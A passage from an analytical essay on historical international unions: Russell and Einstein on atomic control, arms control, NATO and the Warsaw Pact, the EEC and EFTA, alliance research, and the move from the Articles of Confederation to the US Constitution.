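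Like Einstein, the British philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted a world government, but he thought Moscow would accept one only if it was afraid to refuse. In a November 1947 magazine article, "Still Time for Good Sense", he called on the United States to organise a "Grand Alliance" of countries willing to accept international control of atomic energy. He expected that nearly every country outside the Soviet camp would join and that they could then press Moscow to agree.

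Einstein called the article brilliant and offered to reprint it as a pamphlet if Russell would change six passages. Blitz (2000), in *Russell, Einstein and the Philosophy of Non-Absolute Pacifism*, reconstructs the exchange from Einstein's marked copy. Einstein defended part of the Soviet case against the Baruch Plan because the plan made immediate demands on Moscow but let Washington choose when to hand over its bombs. He objected to a passage suggesting that the Soviet Union was waiting until it could win an atomic war, because he feared it would encourage Americans who wanted to attack first. He wanted Russell to say less about American leadership, to write of Soviet "self interest" instead of "pressure", and to describe any union without the Soviet Union as a kind of world government instead of an alliance. The remaining changes were minor, and Russell did not object to them.

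Russell rejected the rest in his letter of 24 November 1947. He had favoured appeasement before 1939 and did not want to repeat the mistake. He thought the only hope of peace, a slender one, lay in "frightening Russia". He insisted on American leadership because "without a leader nothing gets done" and smaller countries would be too frightened to act alone. His argument for American leadership is strong, since Einstein never explained who would bring his founders together, and only the United States could have done so.

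Russell was less convincing about Soviet motives. He said he thought Moscow expected to fight a defensive war, not an aggressive one, and added that "the line of action is the same in either case." But by the logic of the security dilemma, a threat that might stop an aggressor would probably make a frightened government arm faster.

Russell's policy could also have led to war. In a pamphlet the same year, he argued that if diplomatic pressure failed, war would come sooner or later, and would do less damage if it came soon. Historians still dispute whether he advocated a preventive war. Blitz finds that he advocated one in private letters but always attached conditions in public.

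Einstein thought the United States had to keep a stock of bombs to deter attack but should promise not to use them first. In a 1948 letter that the History News Network quotes, he wanted Moscow to see that it would gain nothing from aggression and that joining had advantages. He and Russell therefore agreed on deterrence but disagreed about using fear to make Moscow join.

### Urey turns to a union of the free

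Harold Urey, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist who had worked on the bomb, was vice-chairman of Einstein's committee, but his own plan was closer to Streit's. In *Time for Union of the Free*, a 1947 article in Streit's magazine, Urey explained why he had given up on the Baruch Plan. He had supported it partly as an experiment, since the negotiations would show whether governments were ready for a limited world government. The Authority might have grown into one because it would soon have needed courts and an income. When the Soviet Union and Poland proposed nothing constructive in return, he concluded that a world government could not include them for the time being.

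He guessed that the Soviet leaders could not let inspectors in, because the visitors would find prison camps and discover how weak the country was, and Soviet citizens might learn how much better people lived in the West. If he was right, the Soviet government objected to foreigners seeing the country at all, so no change to the voting rules could have satisfied it.

Urey proposed a federal union of as many countries as possible, built around the western democracies, with control over war, foreign policy and probably trade, and with the power to tax. He did not think it would give away atomic secrets, because some scientists in Britain, France and Denmark already knew a great deal about the bomb. American law did not bind them, but a federation's laws could bind them directly, as Hamilton had argued a union's laws should bind individuals.

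The union would create what Urey, like Streit, called an "unbalance" of power. He hoped it would push totalitarian government eastward and perhaps transform Russia itself. He ruled out attacking the Soviet Union but dismissed its likely dislike of the plan, writing, "I do not care much whether she likes it or not". He admitted that the chance of the plan leading to war might be above 50%. His only defense was that the alternatives were just as dangerous and had no constructive aim.

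That comparison depended on Urey's belief that war was coming anyway. In July 1947, according to Time's *Atomic Age* (1947), he predicted that the Soviet Union would have a stockpile of bombs within eight years and that war would then be inevitable. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in just over two years, but no such war followed, so forming a union with an even chance of causing one would have been a terrible choice.

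### Agreements between two camps

The world divided into two camps, NATO and the Warsaw Pact. Neither accepted a common government, but they made agreements with each other. After Stalin's death in 1953, President Eisenhower proposed an international agency to promote peaceful atomic energy. Da Silva Neto and Kojevnikov write that the Soviet Union welcomed the idea, which fitted its wish for better relations and recognition as a nuclear power.

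The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began work in 1957. *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, a 2026 essay, rightly calls it much weaker than the agency proposed in 1946. Countries own their mines and reactors, and the IAEA checks that they do not divert material to weapons. The advisers of 1946 had thought such checks inadequate, and there is some support for their view in the secret weapons programme that Iraq ran in the 1980s while under IAEA inspection.

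Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept inspections. In return, they would get help with peaceful atomic energy, and the five countries that had already tested bombs promised to negotiate towards disarmament. The United States and the Soviet Union drafted much of the treaty together because neither wanted more nuclear powers, even among its own allies. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s, but nine have it today. The treaty is only part of the reason, since American and Soviet protection also reduced their allies' need for a bomb. It also did not stop North Korea, which joined the treaty but later left it and built a bomb.

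In May 1972 the two powers limited their missile defences and froze the number of their long-range missile launchers. Three things that had been missing in 1946 made this possible. Each side had a large arsenal, so they could accept limits together without either having to disarm first. Each side could count the other's launch sites by satellite, without sending inspectors. And because each side had thousands of warheads, a few hidden missiles would not have won a war. In terms of the earlier model, a side that cheated would have gained less and been caught sooner.

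*Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, takes the 1972 agreements as evidence that bitter rivals can cooperate on matters of survival. The agreements do show this, but the United States and the Soviet Union signed them only after 23 years in which both had the bomb. The agreements also limited the arms race without ending it. That year a committee of the U.S. Congress published a study of the Baruch Plan, with a foreword that expressed hope that the costly competition might soon be over. The world's stock of warheads kept growing until 1986, when it reached about 70,000.

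Russell and Einstein also turned to more limited goals, as some atomic scientists had done much earlier. Wittner, in *Einstein's Postwar Campaign to Save the World from Nuclear Destruction*, quotes an early statement from a Chicago group that world government would not come in time and that controls were therefore urgent. By 1954 Russell saw the arms race between the two powers as the main danger, and in 1955 he and Einstein issued a joint manifesto, whose signers included the French Communist scientist Frédéric Joliot-Curie. The manifesto welcomed any agreement between East and West that reduced tension, but warned that a ban on hydrogen bombs would not survive the outbreak of a war.

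### Was Russell's forecast wrong, or was the world lucky?

In "The Future of Man", an essay for the *Atlantic* in March 1951, Russell predicted that one of three things would happen before the end of the century "unless something quite unforeseeable occurs". The three outcomes, none of which happened, were the end of human life, the collapse of civilisation after a catastrophic loss of population, and the unification of the world under a single government that held all the major weapons.

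Deterrence between two hostile powers could be foreseen. In 1946 the American strategist Bernard Brodie argued that the main purpose of armed forces would now be to prevent wars instead of winning them. Russell underestimated how cautious frightened governments could be. But a forecast of disaster can fail because the danger was small or because people were lucky, and the following table shows how hard it is to tell which. It assumes the same chance of disaster in each of the 49 years from 1951 to 2000.

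| Chance of disaster each year | Chance of no disaster in 49 years |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95% |
| 1% | 61% |
| 2% | 37% |
| 6% | 5% |

To be 95% sure of disaster by 2000 without a world government, Russell would have had to put the yearly risk at about 6%. Someone who thought in 1951 that 6% and 1% were equally likely should have concluded by 2000, when no disaster had happened, that 1% was almost thirteen times as likely as 6%. But the record is only weak evidence for 0.1% over 1%. The chance of a disaster within a century is 63% at 1% a year and about 10% at 0.1%.

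The near misses suggest that the risk was not tiny. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges near a Soviet submarine carrying a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts its captain wanted to fire, and another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. Neither incident would have led to war unless other people had also made bad decisions, but both happened when the two governments were especially afraid of each other and such decisions were likely.

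The evidence is also biased, because anyone alive to examine it will find that no past war caused human extinction. This bias matters less for Russell's second possibility, a catastrophe that left many people alive to record it.

Luck therefore probably explains much but not all of Russell's failure. The two powers avoided fighting each other directly, set up a hotline between their capitals in 1963, and limited some of their most dangerous weapons. Like agreements in a league, their agreements depended on continued consent. The United States left the treaty on missile defences in 2002, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons expired in February 2026.

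## Have partial unions in fact produced rival blocs?

The Soviet Union and its allies founded the Warsaw Pact six years after NATO began, but the order of the two treaties does not show that one caused the other. People who fear a union of democracies often have this example in mind, and after the Cold War it is easy to believe Schlesinger's warning in *Why a League of Democracies Will Not Work* that such a league would deepen the world's divisions. But if Europe had already split into hostile groups, NATO may only have given one of them a treaty. It also matters whether outsiders could really have joined, since a union that turns applicants away is weak evidence of what open entry can achieve.

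### An offer that London and Paris hoped Moscow would refuse

In June 1947 the American secretary of state, George Marshall, said that the United States would pay for a European recovery programme if the Europeans drew it up together. He excluded no country by name. But according to *New Evidence on the Soviet Rejection of the Marshall Plan, 1947* (Parrish and Narinsky 1994), the British and French foreign ministers, Ernest Bevin and Georges Bidault, invited their Soviet counterpart, Vyacheslav Molotov, to Paris largely to avoid a quarrel with the French left. Each privately told the American ambassador that he hoped the Soviet Union would refuse to take part. They thought Soviet bargaining would delay money that Western Europe needed quickly.

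Stalin's government considered joining anyway. The economist Evgenii Varga advised Molotov that the United States was heading for a slump, with a 20% fall in production and ten million unemployed, and had to lend abroad to sell its goods. If so, Moscow might get credits without accepting harsh conditions. Nikolai Novikov, the ambassador in Washington, suspected a plan for an anti-Soviet bloc but still recommended going to Paris, because Soviet delegates might be able to prevent one. On 22 June Molotov told Poland, Czechoslovakia and Yugoslavia to ask to take part. He brought a delegation of more than a hundred, which suggests he meant to negotiate.

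The talks broke down over how closely the plan would tie its members together. Britain and France wanted a joint committee to examine each country's needs and fit them into one programme. Molotov wanted to add up the national requests and send the total to Washington, and he wanted guarantees about German reparations. He walked out on 3 July, warning that the British and French plan would "split Europe into two groups of states".

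The prospect of American money nearly brought Czechoslovakia and Poland to the next conference without the Soviet Union. On 7 July Czechoslovakia accepted its invitation. Molotov had at first encouraged this, hoping that the Czechoslovaks would disrupt the meeting and lead other delegations out, but he changed his mind within days. On 9 July Stalin told a Czechoslovak delegation in Moscow that going to Paris would help to isolate the Soviet Union, and that he saw it as "a question of friendship". The journal *Bohemia* later published the Czechoslovak minutes of the meeting, with commentary by Kaplan and Mastný. Czechoslovakia withdrew its acceptance, and Poland, which had also been keen to attend, stayed away.

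In the earlier ten-state model, a rival group could keep its members by offering them more than the union did, but its strongest state could not threaten them. Stalin could threaten the Poles and Czechoslovaks, and the more attractive they found the American offer, the more dangerous it looked to him.

In September 1947 nine communist parties met in Poland and founded the Cominform to coordinate their work. The papers of Andrei Zhdanov, who planned the meeting for Stalin, show that it was mainly a response to the Marshall Plan. A Hungarian delegate reported at the meeting that his country had not yet settled whether it would be a people's democracy or a "bourgeois" one, but two years later Hungary was a one-party state. Communists took full control of Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and in January 1949 the Soviet Union and five allies founded Comecon, an economic organisation. Moscow later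 did much the same in satellite communications, setting up Intersputnik alongside the American-led Intelsat.

Before Marshall spoke, communists already dominated the governments of Poland, Romania and Bulgaria, the atomic energy talks were making no progress, and in March 1947 President Truman had promised to help countries resist communism. Parrish nonetheless concludes that Stalin had hoped for limited cooperation and gave up that hope because of the Marshall Plan. Parrish's evidence includes Korea, where Soviet negotiators agreed early in 1947 to resume work on a joint government, but the talks failed after Molotov left Paris. Some historians doubt that Stalin ever meant to unite Korea. *The Advent of Neo-Revisionism?* (Bischof, 2005) responds to two other scholars who also hold that the Soviet turn to cold war "followed rather than preceded" the breakdown in Paris.

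The timing supports Parrish. The Soviet government told its allies to apply for the programme and within three weeks forbade them to do so, which suggests it had probably changed its mind about what the programme was for. But the records of Stalin's deliberations were still closed when Parrish wrote. A friendlier invitation might not have helped either, because Stalin objected to common institutions and to Western influence in Eastern Europe, and a joint recovery plan would have involved both. The Marshall Plan seems to have hardened and completed a division that was already well advanced.

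### Which came first, NATO or the Soviet bloc?

The Soviet Union had a military bloc before NATO existed. By March 1948 it had signed mutual defence treaties with Poland, Czechoslovakia, Romania, Hungary and Bulgaria, and it had troops in several of them. Britain, France and the three Low Countries signed their own defence treaty that month, a few weeks after the communist takeover in Prague. In June Soviet forces cut the roads and railways to West Berlin. Twelve states signed the North Atlantic Treaty in April 1949. Moscow protested but did not create a matching organisation for six years, because it could already command its allies' armies.

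In March 1954 the Soviet government said it was willing to consider joining NATO. The United States, Britain and France refused in May. Lord Ismay, NATO's secretary general, compared the request to an unrepentant burglar asking to join the police. NATO was thus closed to the state that mattered most, though the Soviet request was not very sincere. Molotov had told his colleagues that the West would probably refuse and would then look like the organiser of an aggressive bloc. If it accepted, he expected Soviet membership to change the alliance completely. He was right about that, because NATO decides by consensus and a Soviet member could have blocked any decision. An alliance against a particular state therefore cannot admit that state and still serve its purpose.

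After the Korean War began in 1950, the United States wanted West German soldiers to help defend Western Europe. NATO's members agreed in October 1954 to admit West Germany, which joined early in May 1955. On 14 May, the Soviet Union and seven other states responded by signing the Warsaw Pact.

West Germany's entry into NATO was more than a pretext for the Warsaw Pact. Germany had invaded the Soviet Union only fourteen years earlier, in a war that killed about 27 million Soviet people, and Moscow had warned that it would respond if West Germany rearmed inside NATO. But the pact also gave Moscow a new reason to keep troops in Hungary and Romania. They were there officially to protect supply lines to the Soviet zone of Austria, and on 15 May the occupying powers signed a treaty to leave Austria. The pact was also something Moscow could trade, since its members promised to dissolve it if all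 of Europe agreed on a common security treaty. West German entry therefore explains the pact's date and form much better than it explains why Eastern Europe was in a Soviet bloc.

The Warsaw Pact's treaty was open to any state, whatever its social system, so both alliances could claim to welcome newcomers. They differed in how they treated members that wanted to leave. After France quit NATO's military command in 1966, the allies moved their headquarters to Belgium. Soviet troops overthrew Hungary's government within days of its announcement in November 1956 that it was leaving the Warsaw Pact. The pact lasted less than two years after the communist governments fell. By 2009 every country that had belonged to it, apart from the Soviet Union, was in NATO, with East Germany entering as part of a united Germany. Most of the pact's founding members had not themselves been hostile to the Western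 union, but the Soviet Union had kept them out of it.

### The rival that dissolved into the union

The European Economic Community also acquired a rival organisation, but that rivalry ended differently. In 1957, France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed the Treaty of Rome, agreeing to form a customs union and make some economic policy together. Britain disliked the common institutions and proposed a looser free-trade area that would include the Community and most of the rest of Western Europe. France ended talks on the proposal in November 1958.

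Britain, Austria, Denmark, Norway, Portugal, Sweden and Switzerland then founded the European Free Trade Association (EFTA), which began work in May 1960. They wanted free trade in industrial goods and hoped to bargain with the Six as a group. In August 1961, Britain applied to join the Community.

The treaty allowed any European state to apply to join, but every member had a veto. President Charles de Gaulle of France vetoed Britain's entry in 1963 and, after Britain applied again, in 1967. He thought Britain would bring American influence with it. Britain joined in 1973 with Denmark and Ireland, followed by Portugal in 1986 and Austria and Sweden in 1995. Of EFTA's seven founders, only Norway and Switzerland have never joined, and both trade with the EU under agreements that give them access to much of its market.

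EFTA was easy to leave because its members kept their own tariffs on outside goods, so the others had no common system to rebuild when one left. In 1972 the remaining members made free-trade agreements with the Community, and the two groups began to overlap.

The more important reason for the peaceful outcome is that nobody feared an attack. Four of the seven belonged to NATO, as did all of the Six, and the other three were neutral. Exporters shut out of a growing market wanted their governments to get them access to it, as Baldwin's domino theory predicts. No British or Danish government would have lost its hold on power by joining. The Community did exclude dictatorships, and in the 1960s it would not admit Spain under General Franco. Franco took a trade agreement in 1970 instead, and Spain joined just over ten years after his death. So an excluded autocrat does not always organise against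 a union of democracies, though Franco had no bloc to lead and depended on the United States for his security.

The Cold War affected even this case. Austria, Sweden and Finland waited decades to join the Community, partly because they feared Moscow would see membership as compromising their neutrality. All three applied between 1989 and 1992, as Soviet power was collapsing.

### Did NATO's enlargement turn Russia hostile?

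NATO's growth after 1991 is a better test than its founding, because the old division had mostly gone. The United States began with an inclusive scheme, the Partnership for Peace, which NATO launched in January 1994 and offered to the former Warsaw Pact members, the Soviet successor states and the neutrals. Partners would train with NATO and share defence plans. NATO promised to consult any partner that felt directly threatened, but did not promise to defend it. More than twenty states joined that year, including Ukraine and Russia. American officials had described the idea to President Boris Yeltsin in October 1993 as partnership for all instead of membership for some, and he was delighted.

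The Partnership avoided drawing a line across Europe by withholding what Poland and its neighbours wanted most, a guarantee against Russia. These countries lobbied for full NATO membership, and both parties in Washington came to support them. By December 1994 Yeltsin was warning of a "cold peace". Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic joined NATO in March 1999, and seven more countries, three of them former Soviet republics, joined in 2004. The Partnership continued, mainly as preparation for membership. The historian Mary Sarotte has argued that Washington abandoned the more inclusive course too soon. A slower approach might have kept more Russians in favour of cooperation, but it would have left Poland and the Baltic states unprotected if Russia had turned hostile for other reasons.

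Sakwa (2024), in *The international system and the clash of world orders*, argues that enlargement was a disastrous mistake. In his view, the Western bloc should have dissolved when its opponent did, but instead it took in most of Europe except Russia and so continued the logic of the Cold War. It began to treat its own rules as a substitute for those of the UN, and bombed Yugoslavia and invaded Iraq without the Security Council's approval. Russia, China and some middle powers then formed a counter-movement, which Sakwa calls a "Political East". He does not think it is a bloc of the old kind, because China rejects formal alliances.

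The best evidence for this view is that Russians who agreed on little else objected to enlargement. Yeltsin objected when he still depended on Western support. In February 2008 William Burns, the American ambassador in Moscow, told his government that Ukrainian entry was the brightest of red lines for the Russian elite, not only for Vladimir Putin. That April NATO declared that Ukraine and Georgia would become members, but gave them no date or protection. Russia invaded Georgia in August, after fighting broke out over the breakaway region of South Ossetia. In December 2021 Russia demanded that NATO rule out further enlargement and pull its forces out of the countries that had joined since 1997. Two months later it began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

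NATO was never really open to Russia either. Yeltsin raised the possibility of membership in 1991, and Putin raised it again in 2000. No Western government ruled it out in principle, but none prepared for it.

In *A World of Blocs?*, Friedberg (2023) blames Moscow and Beijing. In his account, both governments wanted spheres of influence, saw American power as the obstacle, and regarded liberal ideas as a threat to their own rule. Russia's invasion of Ukraine was supposed to prevent NATO from expanding, but it led Finland and Sweden, which had stayed out of the alliance throughout the Cold War, to decide to join out of fear. It also made Russia dependent on China.

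Several facts support Friedberg. Russia cooperated with NATO after the enlargements of 1999 and 2004, for instance by letting supplies for Afghanistan cross its territory. In 2002 Putin said that Ukraine's relations with NATO were a matter for Ukraine and NATO. NATO had told Russia in 1997 that it did not intend to station substantial combat forces permanently in the new member states, and in 2013 the United States withdrew its last battle tanks from Europe. Russia seized Crimea the next year, when Western forces on the continent were weaker than they had been for decades and Ukraine was non-aligned by law. In a 2021 essay Putin argued that Russians and Ukrainians were one people, which is a claim on Ukraine and has little to do with NATO. When Finland joined in 2023 and more than doubled NATO's land border with Russia, Moscow moved many of its troops from the Finnish border to Ukraine, although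 it has since begun to build new bases near Finland.

The crisis of 2014 began with a different union, the EU. In November 2013 Ukraine's president, under Russian pressure, refused to sign a trade and association agreement with the EU, and the protests that followed drove him from office. Russia wanted Ukraine in a customs union with Belarus and Kazakhstan. Members of a customs union have to apply its common tariff, so Ukraine could not join and also abolish its tariffs on EU goods. It had to choose, and that choice made an economic union with no army a source of conflict. Sweden had not faced such a choice in 1972, when it was able to keep free trade with both Western European trade groups.

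Friedberg and Sakwa both describe a process in which each side's response confirms the other's fears, and they disagree mainly about who started it. NATO enlargement probably made Russia more hostile and helped Putin justify his policy. But it does not explain why he annexed territory, since annexation does nothing to make NATO weaker or more distant. NATO's 2008 promise that Ukraine and Georgia would one day become members looks like the worst of the available choices, because it gave Russia a reason to act before membership protected them.

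Russia has fought wars against two countries to which NATO promised membership and has invaded none that NATO admitted. This is weaker evidence that the alliance deters than it appears, because Russia may have cared more about Ukraine than about Estonia, and NATO may have hesitated over Ukraine for that reason. The statistical research has the same problem.

### Two centuries of alliances

Political scientists have compared thousands of pairs of states to find out whether alliances prevent attacks or provoke them. Most of these studies treat each combination of a possible attacker, a possible target and a year as one observation. The outcome they measure is usually a militarised dispute, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another.

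In "Do Alliances Deter Aggression?" (2003), Brett Ashley Leeds used data for 1816 to 1944 and separated alliances by what their members had promised. States were less likely to start a dispute with a country whose allies had promised to defend it. They were more likely to start one if their own allies had promised to join an attack or to stay neutral. This suggests that a union based on a purely defensive promise is safer than one based on a general promise of support.

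In *Do Alliances Really Deter* (2015), Kenwick, Vasquez and Powers examined what happens after states form alliances. They divided the record into ten-year periods, noted whether a state formed an alliance in the fifth year, and compared the amount of conflict before and after. Chicago Policy Review's *Do Alliances Actually Make States More Secure?* reports that the evidence showed alliances do not prevent war. In *Theory, data, and deterrence* (2017), Leeds and Johnson replied that their finding that alliances deter conflict held under many of their critics' changes to the research design.

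James Morrow then reanalysed the data from both sides of this debate in *When Do Defensive Alliances Provoke Rather than Deter?* (2017). His results suggest that alliances provoke only when the opposing states have no recent history of conflict or alliances, and deter when they have such a history. If this is right, a new union is most likely to provoke conflict where there was little before. States that are already enemies expect alliances against them, so they learn less when one forms.

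### Why cause is so hard to establish

States look for allies when they expect to be attacked, so a simple comparison of states with and without allies can make a useful alliance look harmful. In a hypothetical world of 200 countries, half have a dangerous neighbour. Without allies, these countries each have a 20% chance of being attacked within ten years, and the safer countries have a 2% chance. An alliance halves a country's risk. If 80 of the endangered countries and 20 of the safer ones find allies, an average of 8.2% of the allied countries will be attacked, compared with 5.6% of the countries without allies.

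| | With allies | Expected attacks | Without allies | Expected attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous neighbour | 80 | 8.0 | 20 | 4.0 |
| Safe | 20 | 0.2 | 80 | 1.6 |
| All | 100 | 8.2 | 100 | 5.6 |

Countries with allies suffer nearly 50% more attacks, although every alliance cuts the risk in half.

The bias can also run the other way. Suppose that alliances have no effect, but that cautious great powers protect twenty of the endangered countries and eighty of the safe ones. The hundred allied countries can then expect 5.6 attacks in total and the others 16.4, so alliances seem to prevent two-thirds of attacks. A researcher could correct for this by comparing countries that face equal danger, but danger depends partly on what a hostile government intends, and nobody has good data on that. Comparing the years before and after an alliance does not remove the problem, since a state often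 signs just as the danger is growing.

Campbell (2019), in *Alliances and Conflict, or Conflict and Alliances*, tried to avoid this problem using data from 1816 to 2000. He jointly estimated whether a state had a relevant defensive ally and whether another state started a dispute with it, allowing unmeasured causes to affect both. The method works best with a variable that changes a state's need for allies but does not otherwise affect its chance of being attacked. Campbell used infant mortality, on the theory that a government under pressure to spend on health will leave more of its defence to allies. With this correction, he found that alliances neither deterred nor provoked disputes.

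The result depends heavily on infant mortality having no other connection with attack. Campbell controlled for income and recent civil war, but high infant mortality may also indicate a weak state that looks easy to defeat. Williams (2026) ran a simpler test in the online textbook *Alliances and War* and also found no significant effect between 1816 and 2014. Williams warns that the test counted alliances that would not have applied to the attacker in question, and that an average effect of zero could result from some alliances deterring attack and others provoking it.

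Researchers have recently turned to the question of when alliances work. Hwang (2025), in *The restraint effect of alliances on military responses during crises*, found that a major power in a defence pact tends to hold its partners back in a crisis, especially during the Cold War. This finding bears on the fear that members of a strong union will behave recklessly. The evidence for that fear is mixed at best, according to Good Authority, a website where political scientists explain their research. Chiba, Johnson and Leeds (2025), in *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?*, estimate that states honoured about two-thirds of the alliance commitments that wars triggered over the past two centuries, somewhat fewer than the three-quarters estimated in earlier work. The figure may be too low for alliances in general, because attackers usually choose victims whose allies look unreliable.

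All these studies concern attacks on particular states. Zeev Maoz came closer to the question of rival blocs in a 2006 article that measured how polarised the whole network of alliances was in each year from 1816 to 2002. His index is highest when states form two equal groups with close ties inside each and none between them, and it falls when states have allies in both. Years with more polarised alliances tended to have more conflict. It is even harder here to show that polarisation caused the conflict, because there is only one world to observe in each year, and states that expect a general war will choose sides before it starts. The Cold War also fits the pattern badly if great-power war is the outcome that matters, since two tightly organised alliances faced each other for decades without fighting directly, possibly because of nuclear weapons.

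### When outsiders join and when they organise

| Union | Had the states already divided? | Could outsiders join? | What outsiders did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marshall Plan, 1947 | Largely | Yes on paper, but the organisers hoped for a Soviet refusal | Moscow kept its partners out and founded the Cominform and Comecon |
| NATO, 1949–55 | Yes | West Germany could; the Soviet Union could not | Moscow turned its existing bloc into the Warsaw Pact |
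| European Economic Community, from 1958 | Only over trade | Yes, but France kept Britain out for a decade | Seven founded EFTA, and five of them later joined |
| NATO after 1991 | Much less than before | Most of Eastern Europe could; Russia could only in theory | Most joined; Russia fought two countries that hoped to |

Formal openness explains little about which outsiders joined a union and which opposed it. The Soviet Union was invited to join the Marshall Plan but organised against it, while Britain kept applying to the European Communities after France had vetoed its entry twice. Britain stood to lose some freedom over trade and farming by joining, whereas Stalin stood to lose control of Eastern Europe and perhaps, once foreigners and their money came in, some control at home. Outsiders joined when their governments could expect to survive membership and did not see the union as a military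 threat.

In each hostile case, one great power organised the rival bloc, rather than the excluded states banding together on their own. Many of its partners would have preferred the union or joined it as soon as they were free to. Franco's Spain and neutral Switzerland had no such leader and formed no bloc. This complicates the advice to keep a union open to new members. Open entry reassures small states, but a great power that relies on those states as a buffer loses part of it whenever one of them joins. The Partnership for Peace and the free-trade agreements of 1972 caused less alarm because countries could take part without giving up their other ties.

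Four cases are a small sample, and they are less independent than they look because all are European and Moscow was the chief outsider in three. What looks like a general rule about great powers may partly be a fact about Russia. It may not apply to China, which leads one of the AI groupings of 2026 but has no ring of satellite states to lose.

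## Can a league be designed to grow into a federation?

Between the 1950s and the 1990s, the European Community absorbed most of a rival trade group and gained powers that no league has had. Hamer wanted his community of democracies to copy it for this reason. Many supporters of limited unions hope that a weak union will grow stronger in the same way. But a weak union can also reduce the pressure to unite further, because governments that have dealt with their most urgent problem together may see no reason to give up more power.

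### Three theories of growth

David Mitrany, a Romanian-born political scientist who worked in London, proposed separate international agencies instead of a federation. In his pamphlet *A Working Peace System* (1943), he suggested one agency for each task that crosses borders, such as shipping or aviation. Each agency's powers and membership would depend on its task. He admired the Tennessee Valley Authority, the American power agency that Lilienthal ran, which built dams across several states without a constitutional amendment. *From the Private to the Public and Back Again* (Rosenboim, 2013) shows that he also learned from business, and he became an adviser to Unilever in 1943. Mitrany hoped that such agencies would "make frontiers meaningless". He objected that a regional federation would have its own frontier and might behave like a larger nation-state. On his theory, functionalism, we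 should expect many useful agencies but no world government.

The American political scientist Ernst Haas borrowed Mitrany's method but expected it to lead somewhere else. In *The Uniting of Europe* (1958), he described integration as a process in which politicians and interest groups shift their loyalties and activities to a new centre. It would end in "a new political community, superimposed over the pre-existing ones". Haas called the driving force "spillover", and Niemann and Schmitter (2009), in *Neofunctionalism*, distinguish three kinds:

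- Tasks depend on each other. A common market in coal, for instance, means little if national railways charge more to carry foreign coal.
- Companies, unions and civil servants who benefit from common rules begin to lobby for more of them.
- The staff of the common institutions arrange deals in which each government gives way on one subject and gains on another.

Haas at first thought this would happen almost automatically. He predicted that a political community would form in Europe before the Treaty of Rome's twelve-year transition period ended in December 1969.

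Altiero Spinelli, an Italian anti-fascist, thought governments would never give up their essential powers in small steps. He wrote a manifesto with Ernesto Rossi in 1941, while Mussolini's government held them on the island of Ventotene. *The Ventotene Manifesto* (Spinelli, Rossi and Colorni, 1944) predicted that Germany's defeat would open a "brief, intense period of general crisis" in which the old states could be recast. If federalists missed this chance, it argued, the classes that had benefited from the nation-states would rebuild them. It mocked democrats whose "crowning dream is a constituent assembly", on the grounds that such assemblies were too slow for a revolution. By the 1950s, Spinelli himself wanted a constituent assembly, modelled on the Philadelphia convention.

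*Altiero Spinelli and the Idea of the US Constitution* (Glencross, 2009) explains how Spinelli defended that model against functionalists. They argued that the American states, unlike Europe's, had shared a language and similar economies and had little experience of independence, so Europe could reach a federation only at the end of a long process. Spinelli pointed out that many Americans of the 1780s had also thought a federation impossible.

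If Haas was right, powers should spread from one subject to the next without a major break. Spinelli's view implies instead that gradual growth should stall when it reaches taxes and armies, and that federations should come from a founding act in a crisis.

### America breaks its own rule

The Articles of Confederation were very hard to amend because every state legislature had to agree. In February 1781, a month before the Articles took effect, Congress asked the states for the power to collect a 5% duty on imports to pay its war debts. According to the Center for the Study of the American Constitution's *Grant of Power to Collect Import Duties* (2024), every state except Rhode Island had agreed by autumn 1782. Then Virginia withdrew its consent, and the proposal failed.

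Congress tried again in April 1783 and offered to let the duty expire after 25 years. Nearly three years later, a congressional tally reprinted in The Founders' Constitution's *Article 1, Section 8, Clause 1* showed that seven states had granted the duty in usable form, two had attached conditions and four had agreed to nothing. After an urgent appeal, only New York held out, according to Max Farrand's *The Fathers of the Constitution*. Twelve of the thirteen states had accepted each proposal at some point, but a different state blocked each one.

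Meanwhile Congress depended on requisitions, its requests to the states for money. Farrand writes that these brought in less than $2.5 million in five years. Macmillan's *The Requisition of 1785 and Shays's Rebellion, 1786–1787* reports that New Jersey and Connecticut voted to ignore the 1785 requisition and that New Hampshire towns said they could not pay. Dougherty's *The History of State Compliance* (2009) quotes Oliver Ellsworth of Connecticut, who described the same decay as Hamilton, with states "left to bear the whole burden" becoming "equally remiss".

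Poverty explains only part of this. In *Suppressing Shays' Rebellion*, Cain and Dougherty (1999) studied the revolt of indebted Massachusetts farmers in 1786–87. They conclude that the states had enough resources to fund a national army, but that each had a reason to hold back its contribution. Another essay, *The Articles of Confederation Shows the Need for Direct Taxation?*, treats Congress's difficulty in raising money as a benefit of the system. That view is reasonable for anyone who mainly fears central power, but it doesn't help a union that has to pay for defence.

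The delegates who met in Philadelphia in May 1787 had instructions to revise the Articles. Instead they wrote a new constitution, to take effect among the ratifying states once nine state conventions had approved it. James Madison admitted in *Federalist No. 40* that this departed from their commission. In *Federalist No. 43* (1788), he argued that requiring unanimity would have left everyone at the mercy of "the caprice or corruption of a single member". He defended breaking the Articles' unanimity rule partly by appealing to self-preservation. He also argued that the Articles were a kind of treaty, that one party's breach of a treaty releases the others, and that the states had committed many breaches.

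Madison's second argument is risky for any league, because members break most agreements now and then, and any member could cite a breach to declare the whole agreement void. The argument worked in 1788 because most states wanted the new government anyway. Madison was vaguer about states that refused to ratify, and wrote only that justice and common interest would still bind them to the rest.

Under the nine-state rule, a state that refused to ratify could no longer block the union and would be left outside it. New Hampshire became the ninth state to ratify in June 1788, and the new government began work the next spring with eleven members. North Carolina joined that November. Rhode Island held out until May 1790, when the US Senate passed a bill to cut off trade with it. Its convention then ratified by 34 votes to 32. By the end of 1791 the federal government had collected about $4.4 million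 in import duties, far more than requisitions had produced in twice the time.

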